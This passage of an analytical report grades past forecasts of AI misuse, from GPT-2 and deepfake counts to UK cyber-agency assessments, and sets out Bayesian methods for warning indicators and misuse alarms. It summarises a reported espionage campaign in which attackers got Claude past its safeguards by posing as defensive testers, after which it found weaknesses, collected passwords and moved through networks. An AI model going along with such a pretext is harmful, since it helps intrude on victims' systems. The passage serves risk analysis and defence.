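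OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, after finding "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found no one doing it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release, concluded that the threat from the least skilled attackers was less immediate than the company had thought.

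OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model could explain the lack of misuse before November 2019, but not afterwards, when anyone could download it. There is still no well-known case of serious harm from the model, so the fear of early misuse was mistaken, at least for GPT-2.

OpenAI's longer-term prediction, that misuse would become more likely as models wrote more reliably and coherently, was more accurate. NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* reported in January 2024, almost five years after OpenAI's first warning, that hackers of every type were already using AI to some degree and that it made phishing more convincing. The low level of misuse seen in the months after each release was weak evidence about how people would use the better models that followed.

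### Deepfakes that double every six months

The claim that deepfakes double every six months was based on counts of actual videos. Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos in 2019, almost twice as many as seven months earlier. In 2020 the company, by then called Sensity, found 49,081, and Discover's *Deepfakes* reported that the number was doubling nearly every six months. Sensity could count only the videos it found, so better searching would also have raised the total.

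If the number of deepfake videos had kept doubling every six months from 2019, it would have grown 256-fold to about 3.8 million by 2023. *Artificial intelligence*, published by the United Nations information centre UNRIC, gives an estimated increase of 550%, to 6.5 times the 2019 number. Starting from Deeptrace's count, that is about 95,000 videos, with a doubling time of about 18 months. The two counts may have used different methods, but this could hardly explain a 40-fold gap.

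The projection of 8 million deepfakes in 2025 started from a different figure, which was itself a forecast. In June 2023, The Star's *Elections colliding with AI boom* (2023) reported an estimate from DeepMedia, another company working on detection tools. With more than half the year left, DeepMedia expected people to share about 500,000 video and voice deepfakes on social media in 2023.

In early 2025, the UK government's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public* projected eight million deepfakes for 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023. Biometric Update's *UK government declares deepfakes ‘greatest challenge of the online age’* repeated the projection that February. The government gave no source or method, but 500,000 doubled every six months for two years is exactly eight million, so somebody may have applied the old doubling rule to DeepMedia's forecast for 2023.

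Over the next year, the projection gradually turned into a fact:

- In December 2025 Fortune (2025) published the same two numbers as an estimate by DeepStrike, a cybersecurity company.
- In January 2026 Salivio (2026), in *Deepfake boom fuels relentless wave of celebrity scams*, still described DeepStrike's figure as a projection.
- In February 2026 UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* wrote that 8 million deepfakes "are estimated to have been shared" in 2025.
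- A later UK government case study stated simply that around 8 million "were shared".

Nobody appears to have measured the outcome in the meantime. The Fortune article also put annual growth at nearly 900%, which does not match its own figures. An increase from 500,000 to 8 million in two years requires growth of 300% a year. At 900% a year, the total would have reached 50 million.

The definition changed too. DeepMedia's forecast covered video and voice, while the government's February 2026 announcement also included images. UNRIC cites a 2025 study in which at least 1.2 million children disclosed that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes. If images count, the real total for 2025 could be well above 8 million.

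Recorded incidents have recently grown faster than the doubling rule implies. Surfshark, which sells privacy software, counted 150 deepfake incidents in 2024 and 580 in the first half of 2025, nearly eight times the previous year's rate. This count has the same reporting biases as other incident databases. The rule was badly wrong for 2019–2023, but there is no good measurement to test it against for 2025.

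### The claim that 90% of online content would be synthetic

In 2022 Europol's *Facing Reality* reported that "as much as 90%" of online content "may be synthetically generated by 2026", and attributed the estimate to experts. Taken literally, the sentence allows for any share up to 90%. Others dropped the qualifications when they repeated the estimate. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), for example, summarised it as an estimate that 90% of content "would be generated by AI".

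The closest measurement comes from the marketing company Graphite, which ran a random sample of 55,400 English-language articles from a public web archive through three AI detectors, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). In Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the share of new articles written mainly by AI reaches 36% a year after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and 48% after two years, then stays at about 50% from early 2025. Extending the second year's rise of 12 percentage points would have given a forecast of 60% by late 2025.

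Graphite's study covers only new articles in English, while the forecast by Europol's experts also included videos, images, social media posts and everything already online. AI detectors make mistakes, and many articles mix human and AI writing. Still, the study is good evidence that 90% was too high for articles, which are among the easiest kinds of content to automate.

Even an accurate figure would be a poor forecast of misuse, because an AI-written product review and a fake video made for blackmail would count equally toward it. Europol itself pointed out that people make most synthetic media for games, to improve services or for other harmless purposes.

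### A statistical forecast of recorded incidents

A 2025 forecast based on the AI Incident Database predicted a 6- to 11-fold rise in recorded incidents within five years. Unlike the deepfake projections, it came with a published model and a test against past data.

The model is a Poisson regression in which the expected number of incidents grows by a constant percentage each year. It allows that percentage to change in 2021, when recorded incidents began rising faster, and gives recent years more weight. Another part of the model divides the total among seven kinds of risk, and a simulation produces a 90% range. The modellers also prevented the forecast total from falling.

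For the test, they forecast each year from 2022 to 2024 using only earlier data. They compared the results with a simple rule that takes the average of the previous three years and scales it up by recent growth.

| Year | Recorded incidents | Model's error | Simple rule's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 7 | 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 11 | 55 |
| **Average error** | | **16** | **26** |

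The simple rule was closer in two of the three years, and the model has the lower average error only because of 2024. The modellers then adjusted the width of their 90% range until it contained all three results. This makes the range look well calibrated, but it has not passed a test on new data.

The headline also overstates the growth. The model's range for 2030 is about 1,250 to 2,500 incidents, which is 6 to 11 times the 215 recorded six years earlier, in 2024. The five-year rise from the model's 2025 forecast of 302 is only four- to eightfold.

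In the first result since then, Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 362 incidents for 2025, so the model's central forecast was about 17% too low. Stanford's count for 2024 is 233, compared with the 215 that the modellers used. People keep adding incidents after a year has ended, so the count for that year can change.

The model forecasts that misuse incidents alone will rise from 83 in 2024 to 691 in 2030. But the modellers note that one person compiled about half of the database's reports. If that person stopped, the count could fall sharply even if misuse was rising.

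### The elections of 2024

In March 2024 the Lewiston Tribune (2024) ran an Associated Press story warning that AI was "supercharging the threat of election disinformation worldwide". More than 50 countries were due to vote that year. The warning had some basis, because a man in New Orleans had already said he was hired to imitate President Biden's voice in a message telling New Hampshire Democrats not to vote. But like most other warnings, it included no estimate of how many fakes to expect or what effect they would have.

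The case counts were small. Recorded Future (2024), a company that tracks security threats, collected 82 deepfakes of politicians, journalists and other public figures between July 2023 and July 2024. They came from 38 countries, an average of about two per country, but the company did not claim to have found every case and stopped counting before the US election. Thirty of the countries held elections during that period or had one scheduled for 2024.

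In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. They argued that content similar to the other half could have been made cheaply without AI. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had identified around major elections. Meta had an interest in playing down the problem, and fact-checkers see only some of what people share.

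Romania is the hardest case to grade. Its constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024, and its reasons included undisclosed use of AI in the campaign. But most of the evidence the government released was about coordinated TikTok accounts and paid promotion, so the role of AI remains largely a suspicion.

These counts are strong evidence that deceptive deepfakes did not circulate in large numbers. They are weaker evidence that the few that did circulate had no effect, because they do not measure how many votes changed.

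### The UK cyber agency's 2024 assessment

The NCSC's forecasts are easier to grade because they have dates and use the British probability yardstick. In January 2024 it judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. Its own figures fit this forecast, as it handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. But the figures do not show how many of those attackers used AI.

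The assessment made this problem worse by treating more frequent, complex and damaging attacks as a sign that attackers had learned to use AI effectively. By that standard, any large increase would confirm the forecast, even if a new ransomware gang or a flaw in popular software had caused the increase.

NCSC also judged that "more advanced uses" were unlikely before 2025. This looks correct, since there was no clear public case by then, but the forecast covered only 11 months. NCSC assumed that there would be no breakthrough in transformative AI, and recommended keeping that assumption under review.

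The most detailed forecasts were in a table of how much AI would help different attackers with each part of an intrusion. AI would help novices most with phishing. It would give even the most capable states only "minimal uplift" in lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside a network).

A case from 2025 casts doubt on that last judgement. In November, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about an operation it had detected in September. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which got Anthropic's Claude model to help by falsely presenting the work as defensive security testing. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude did most of the rest, including finding weaknesses, collecting passwords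 and moving through networks. It also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

This is the best-documented case of AI use in a serious intrusion, because Anthropic could see what the attackers asked its model to do. Outside researchers could not fully check the account, since Anthropic did not publish the technical traces they needed. The case shows that AI could carry out lateral movement within the two years the forecast covered, so "minimal uplift" was probably too low. The forecast was not clearly wrong, though, because it is not known from this case how much better the group did than it would have done without AI.

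The campaign also supports the agency's judgement that the threat would come from improvements to existing techniques, since the attackers relied mostly on ordinary, publicly available hacking tools.

### The 2025 assessment and the first automated attacks

In May 2025, the NCSC published new judgements for the period to 2027. The table compares five of them with events up to early December 2026.

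| Judgement | Stated probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI will make intrusions more frequent and intense | 95% or more | The agency reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents |
| AI will mainly improve existing methods | 80–90% | The agency found the new attacks faster and cheaper, but not novel |
| More criminals and states will gain AI intrusion tools | 80–90% | Attackers used cheap open models and resold access to closed ones |
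| Critical systems will become more vulnerable if defences lag | 40–50% | The FBI warned of attacks on critical infrastructure, but this does not settle the question |
| Fully automated, advanced attacks will emerge | 25–35% | Google announced the first in November 2026 |

The first three judgements look right. They were also fairly safe predictions, since criminals were already using AI and its cost was falling. The evidence comes largely from the agency that made the forecasts, so an independent count would be more convincing.

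The fifth is the most informative because many people could reasonably have disagreed with it. A forecast of 25–35% for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.42–0.56, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. One such result does not show that the agency is badly calibrated, because about three in ten events that it calls "unlikely" should happen if it is well calibrated. The outcome is only twice as likely under a forecast of 60% as under one of 30%.

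However, the agency also stated, without giving a probability, that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". If Google's account is right, that was wrong. The agency could reply that it was forecasting "advanced" attacks and that Google's case was not advanced enough, but it did not define "advanced", so nobody can settle the argument. In its favour, it had warned in the same assessment that "technical surprise is likely".

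The agency also considered it highly likely that AI's help in finding and exploiting software flaws would be the most important development. Google's count of attacks through previously unknown flaws jumped in August 2026, which is consistent with this forecast, but the count includes flaws that people found without AI.

### Documented and suspected AI use in autumn 2026

Three reports from late 2026 suggest that AI-assisted attacks increased sharply, but the evidence for AI's role differs.

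CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports the NCSC's warning of 24 November. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted hacks since September and described how attackers combined automated tools with AI models. This is an official judgement about attackers' use of AI from an organisation that investigates attacks. The NCSC also wrote that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, so a rise in attempts need not mean an equal rise in damage.

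The Japanese figures are more dramatic but are weaker evidence about AI. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate had risen about eightfold. AI is suspected in many of the breaches but has not been confirmed case by case. A single flaw in a widely used product could also produce hundreds of reports in a fortnight.

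On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). A warning about targets does not show how many attacks succeeded or whether infrastructure had become easier to break into.

A forecaster should not add the three figures together, because the same attackers may be behind some of the incidents in all of them, and only a fraction of Japan's 830 reports may belong in a count of AI misuse. But authorities in three countries described a rise over the same few months, which makes it much more likely that the agency's forecast of more frequent attacks was right.

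### Whether the errors follow a pattern

These cases suggest that forecasters overestimate how much AI misuse occurs and how much it harms society, but underestimate how quickly AI gains technical skills. Forecasts about GPT-2 and the 2024 elections overestimated misuse or its harm, as did the 90% claim. The NCSC's judgement on automated attacks and the 2022 tournament's forecasts of AI progress underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

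There are also clear exceptions. The incident database recorded more incidents in 2025 than the model had predicted, and the NCSC was right to expect more attacks. If the 2018 scenario about gangs finding software flaws was a forecast, it placed that skill too early.

The sample is too small to establish a pattern. Among the forecasts of volume or harm, four look too high (the six-month doubling rule, the 90% claim, the early misuse of GPT-2 and the disruption of the 2024 elections), and one, the incident count, was too low. If forecasts were equally likely to err in either direction, at least four out of five would still be too high 19% of the time. The cases are also not fully independent, since OpenAI staff helped write the 2018 report.

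This sample is skewed toward alarming forecasts, which get press coverage and are easy to find years later. Few people remember a prediction of a modest rise in fraud. A collection of famous warnings will therefore contain too many overestimates, even if forecasters as a whole are well calibrated.

The pattern could also come from who made the forecasts. Companies that sell deepfake detection supplied the early counts and the figure of 500,000, and they benefit when the problem looks large. The NCSC was more cautious, and its forecast of rising volume did better than theirs. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need forecasts of the same quantity from both kinds of organisation, with the definition and counting method fixed in advance.

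## How to update before and after the first incident

The UK's cyber agency published its two AI forecasts 16 months apart, and AI improved a great deal in between. Forecasters can revise their estimates more often than that, but they need a rule for how much to change them in response to each piece of evidence, including another year without an incident.

### What a quiet year is worth

Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, gives the rule that CIA researchers tested for this purpose:

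revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A 20% chance of war is the same as odds of 1 to 4. Suppose a country moves troops to its border, and an analyst thinks such a move is twice as likely if war is coming as if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds become 2 to 4 and the chance of war rises to 33%.

The same rule applies to years without an incident. Suppose the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic is 1.5% if AI gives attackers real uplift and 0.3% if it does not, the two figures from the 2025 biorisk panel. The probability of a year without such an epidemic is then 98.5% in the first case and 99.7% in the second, so the likelihood ratio is 0.988. Two such years lower the odds of uplift by only about 2.4%, which would move someone who began at 50% to 49.4%. Lowering the odds tenfold would take about 190 such years.

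For any threat, the time without incidents needed to shift the odds tenfold is roughly 2.3 divided by the difference between the two rates. Evidence about common crimes therefore accumulates quickly. Suppose a type of fraud hits a bank once a month on average without AI and five times a month if AI helps, the same fivefold increase. If the odds start even, a month with five frauds would shift them to 57 to 1 in favour of uplift, and a month with one would shift them to 11 to 1 against it. Smaller effects take longer to detect. If AI raised the rate by only 50%, a tenfold shift would typically take about two years.

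Waiting is therefore a reasonable way to learn about fraud, phishing and ordinary ransomware, where each incident does limited damage and the next few months will bring many more, but it is useless for AI-assisted epidemics. Some threats fall in between, such as an attack that happens once every five years but that AI might make yearly. It would take about three years without such an attack to shift the odds between those two rates tenfold, and by then attackers would have much better models. Poor detection lengthens all of these periods, by a factor of 25 if only 4% of incidents are recorded.

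A lack of reports is stronger evidence against a threat when that threat would normally have produced some. Schweitzer illustrates this in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* with the Sherlock Holmes story in which the clue is a dog that did not bark. Schweitzer ran regular Bayesian forecasts of war for the CIA in the 1970s, and found that analysts reported events but hardly ever non-events. His partial remedy was to add a question: how likely is it that we would have seen only these events if an attack were coming?

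### Indicators and warning

American intelligence agencies began listing the things a country would probably do before going to war in the late 1940s, after a series of crises that included the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence*, describes how these indicator lists grew into a permanent warning system. An analyst can build one for AI misuse in five steps:

1. Describe how the attack would unfold and list what the attacker must do.
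2. For each item, write down signs that somebody could observe.
3. Keep the signs that would be much rarer if no attack were coming.
4. Agree in advance how far each sign should move the forecast.
5. Compare the list with what has happened, on fixed dates.

This procedure resembles one by Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson that the business intelligence firm Proactive Worldwide (2019) uses in its training. The fourth step adds the numbers needed for Bayes' rule.

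Suppose a hospital group estimates a 5% chance that a gang will use AI agents to attack it in the next three months. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Sign | If an attack is coming | If not | Likelihood ratio if seen | If not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals offer the group's passwords for sale | 40% | 10% | 4 | 0.67 |
| Automated agents probe the whole network in one week | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.50 |
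| A similar hospital reports an attack by AI agents | 30% | 10% | 3 | 0.78 |

If the group sees the first two signs but not the third, its estimate rises from 5% to 33%. If it looks for all three and finds none, the estimate falls to 1.3%. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signs are independent once we know whether an attack is coming. If the same ordinary thief stole the passwords and probed the network, the calculation counts one piece of evidence twice.

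*The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* (Fisk) describes how the CIA tried this approach on a real crisis. In August 1969 several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. Six analysts gave estimates ranging from 20% to 85%. Each week they gave a new direct estimate and judged how probable the week's events would have been with and without a coming attack. For five of the six, the probability calculated from those judgements stayed below the direct estimate. There was no attack, so the calculated probabilities were more accurate for those five.

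That is weak evidence for the method, because anything that lowered the estimates would have won. Schweitzer's later forecasts have the same limitation, since none of the wars they covered broke out during the forecasting period. The better argument for the method is that it showed where the analysts disagreed. One thought the Soviet premier's visit to Beijing was irrelevant, while another took it as a strong sign that there would be no war.

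### Pearl Harbor

Even good indicators can be missed among other signals. In late 1941, before the attack on Pearl Harbor, American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. Much of what the United States knew pointed to an attack in South-East Asia, which Japan also carried out. Naval intelligence had lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers because their radios had gone silent, and assumed they were in home waters.

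Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, argue that this silence carried considerable information and that analysts misread it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the carriers had a 90% chance of going silent if they were sailing to attack Hawaii and a 30% chance if they weren't. An analyst who had put the chance of such an attack at 4% should have raised it to 11% because of the silence. Grabo thinks even a 10% estimate would probably have led commanders to disperse the fleet.

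Commanders may still hesitate at 11%. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes Schelling's foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the Pearl Harbor attack, in which he wrote that people tend to wait until they are certain before acting, and by then it is usually too late.

Hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were. JASON warned that anyone can pick out the important clues after an attack, but that this doesn't show the clues were distinctive enough to find beforehand. It criticised an exercise in which the players knew that the data contained a real plot. A fairer test would have many rounds, most of them with no threat to find. AI companies could test their own indicators of misuse this way.

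### False alarms at a low base rate

Suppose an AI company has an alarm to detect when somebody is using its model to prepare an attack that would do $1 billion of damage. Such preparations are under way in one week out of 500. The alarm goes off in 90% of those weeks and in 2% of the others. Over ten years it will go off about 11 times, and about ten of those alarms will be false. Each time it goes off, there is an 8% chance that somebody is preparing an attack.

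Whether a probability of 8% justifies a response depends on the response. In the table, each measure replaces the cheaper one above it, and the threshold is the probability at which the extra protection becomes worth the extra cost. The figures are again invented.

| Response | Cost each time | Share of attacks prevented | Worth it above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | $100,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
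| Access for vetted users only | $10 million | 50% | 2.5% |
| Withdrawing the model | $150 million | 80% | 47% |

The company should restrict access whenever the alarm goes off. Compared with closer monitoring alone, restricting access 11 times would cost about $110 million more and prevent about $370 million of damage on average. Withdrawing the model would need stronger evidence. If investigators recognise 90% of real plots and wrongly confirm only 5% of false alarms, their confirmation would raise the chance of a real plot from 8% to 62%, which is high enough to justify withdrawal.

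The staff have to know in advance that most alarms will be false, or they will stop responding. Grabo gives the example of Hitler's attack on Western Europe, which he postponed repeatedly, often at the last minute. The warnings had been valid when the Allies received them, but the delays led to disbelief, and the French and Dutch failed to alert their forces for the attack on 10 May 1940.

Punishing false alarms can discourage useful warnings. According to JASON, the Chinese government introduced penalties for inaccurate earthquake warnings after a long run of failed ones. An official who faces such a penalty has little reason to report an 8% chance of an earthquake, even when acting on it would be worthwhile.

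### Ranking the evidence before an attack

The next table ranks six kinds of evidence by how much each should raise the estimated odds of a serious AI-assisted attack within two years. The probabilities are illustrative, and the right values would differ between, say, power grids and epidemics.

| Evidence | If an attack is coming | If not | Likelihood ratio if seen | If not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
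| A near miss in which the attacker relied on AI | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 |
| The arrest of a plotter who was using AI | 30% | 3% | 10 | 0.72 |
| A trial in which AI gives people clear uplift | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.50 |
| A rise in serious requests that a company blocks | 80% | 40% | 2 | 0.33 |
| A model that passes capability tests | 95% | 65% | 1.5 | 0.14 |
| Talk about AI on criminal forums | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 0.40 |

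Near misses and arrests are strong evidence, but their absence means little because most years would have none anyway. Models now pass so many capability tests that another pass barely changes the odds, whereas a convincing failure would be good evidence that attackers cannot yet use the attack route being tested.

All six can mislead. In a near miss, the attacker may have used AI only for something a search engine could have done equally well. Arrests depend on how hard the police look, and chatbots are now so common that investigators will find them on many suspects' phones. If a near miss leads to an arrest, the forecaster should count the two as one piece of evidence.

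Trials measure uplift directly, but their volunteers are not attackers. Goldstein and Sastry point out that the most informative experiment would give the system to real attackers, which would be unethical. Trial results also go out of date quickly, and the trial that found no clear benefit for novices in the laboratory used models from mid-2025.

A count of blocked requests can rise because the company improved its filter or gained users. Goldstein and Sastry recommend asking who made the requests, why, and how often. One terrorist who asks a single question about chemical weapons is much less worrying than dozens of groups that return with follow-up questions.

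Capability tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. A model may have seen the answers during training, which inflates its score, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason not to test it very hard. Forum posts are the weakest evidence because sellers exaggerate what their tools can do and buyers often only want to complain or boast.

### How safeguards and publicity change the risk

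Some events change a risk as well as providing evidence about it. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting strategic missiles in Cuba. He hoped to deter the shipment, so the warning might have lowered the odds of it. Zlotnick imagines an analyst who overlooks this and raises the odds, reasoning mechanically that Kennedy was more likely to give the warning if missiles were on their way. For evidence of this kind, Zlotnick suggests asking what the odds would be now if they had been 1:1 before the evidence arrived. The answer can serve as the likelihood ratio.

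An AI company's announcement of stronger safeguards could likewise point to higher or lower risk. The company may have discovered something alarming, but the safeguards also make its model harder to misuse. Publicity about an attack can make defenders more alert, but it can also give other criminals the idea. After either event, a change in the number of blocked requests means something different than it did before.

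Forecasters can partly address this problem by forecasting the risk both with the current safeguards and without them. A year without incidents under strong safeguards is some evidence that the risk with them is low. It is almost no evidence about the risk without them, so it doesn't justify removing them.

### The first confirmed incident

Under the gamma-Poisson model, the effect of a first incident depends on how much evidence the prior represents. If the prior is equivalent to having seen *a* attacks over a long record, one more attack multiplies the estimated rate by about 1 + 1/*a*. The two forecasters below both start with an estimate of 0.3% a year, and an attack then happens within a year.

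| Prior | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: as if half an attack in 167 years | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Strong: as if six attacks in 2,000 years | 0.3% | 0.35% |

A strong prior could come from 20 years of records in each of 100 similar countries. Nobody has a comparable record for new kinds of AI misuse, so the larger jump in the estimate after the first incident will usually be more reasonable.

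Both calculations assume that the rate has stayed the same. If AI may have raised it from 0.3% to 1.5%, someone who thought the two rates equally likely before an attack should give the higher one 83% afterward, because an attack is five times as probable under that rate. Cancelling this update would take about 130 years without an attack.

Better detection could also produce a first recorded case. Suppose AI-assisted attacks are no more common than before, but investigators have become five times as likely to recognise AI's part in them. A first recorded case is then about as probable as it would be if the attacks had become five times as common. The likelihood ratio between these two explanations is about 1, so the case alone is not evidence for one over the other.

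Old cases can help forecasters tell whether a rise in recorded incidents comes from more misuse or better detection. If a company applies its new detection method to stored records from the previous two years and finds several similar attacks, the misuse isn't new. Forecasters can also check harms that people would notice whether or not they suspected AI, such as hospital closures after cyberattacks. If those have risen as well, a real increase in attacks is more likely, although AI may not be the cause.

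### A routine for updating

A company or government agency could combine these methods as follows:

1. **Date the forecast.** Fix the wording, the deadline and what would count as an incident. Record the base rate, and give separate estimates with and without current safeguards.
2. **Choose the triggers.** For each indicator, write down its likelihood ratio and what the organisation will do if it appears.
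3. **Set review dates.** Monthly reviews suit fraud and quarterly ones suit network intrusions. Forecasts of biological attacks need a review whenever a much more capable model comes out.
4. **Collect separate judgements.** Several people should rate the new evidence before they see each other's answers.
5. **Remove old evidence.** A test of last year's model may say little about this year's risk.
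6. **Score intermediate questions.** These should have answers within a year or so.
7. **Act at the threshold.** Nobody should have to be certain first.

Schweitzer's team learned some practical lessons about the fourth and fifth steps. When analysts' names appeared beside their forecasts, a few adjusted their ratings to get the result they wanted, so the team removed the names. It also replaced any rating of zero with a very small number, because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. To stop old evidence from accumulating, the team recalculated each forecast from the starting estimates using only reports from a fixed recent period, and updated the starting estimates from time to time.

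For the sixth step, a forecaster might ask whether losses reported to the FBI for 2026 will exceed $31 billion, or whether a new laboratory trial will find a gain of at least 10 percentage points for novices by the end of 2027. The forecaster could use the answers to test the assumptions behind a forecast of severe misuse.

The thresholds also have to allow for how long a response takes. Blum and Paté-Cornell's model compares the benefit of waiting for another signal with the risk that the warning will then come too late. If a hospital group needs three months to install offline backups and a gang needs a week to go from first probe to attack, a probe comes too late to be the trigger for buying backups. The group would have to buy them on earlier and weaker evidence, such as falling prices for criminal hacking tools, but could still use a probe as the trigger for disconnecting vulnerable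 systems.

AI companies' published policies often lack such numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no numerical thresholds for risk indicators in one company's framework. The company planned to track unexpected uses of its model after release, but had not set a level that would trigger a response. In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues found that Google DeepMind based its cyber risk threshold on expected harm, OpenAI based its threshold on what a model could do, and Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

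Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum based on expected harm, which outsiders could audit. Their estimates are good enough to set this minimum in cyber but not in biology. In biology, companies could still agree on observable triggers, such as a trial in which novices with AI complete laboratory work that novices without it cannot.
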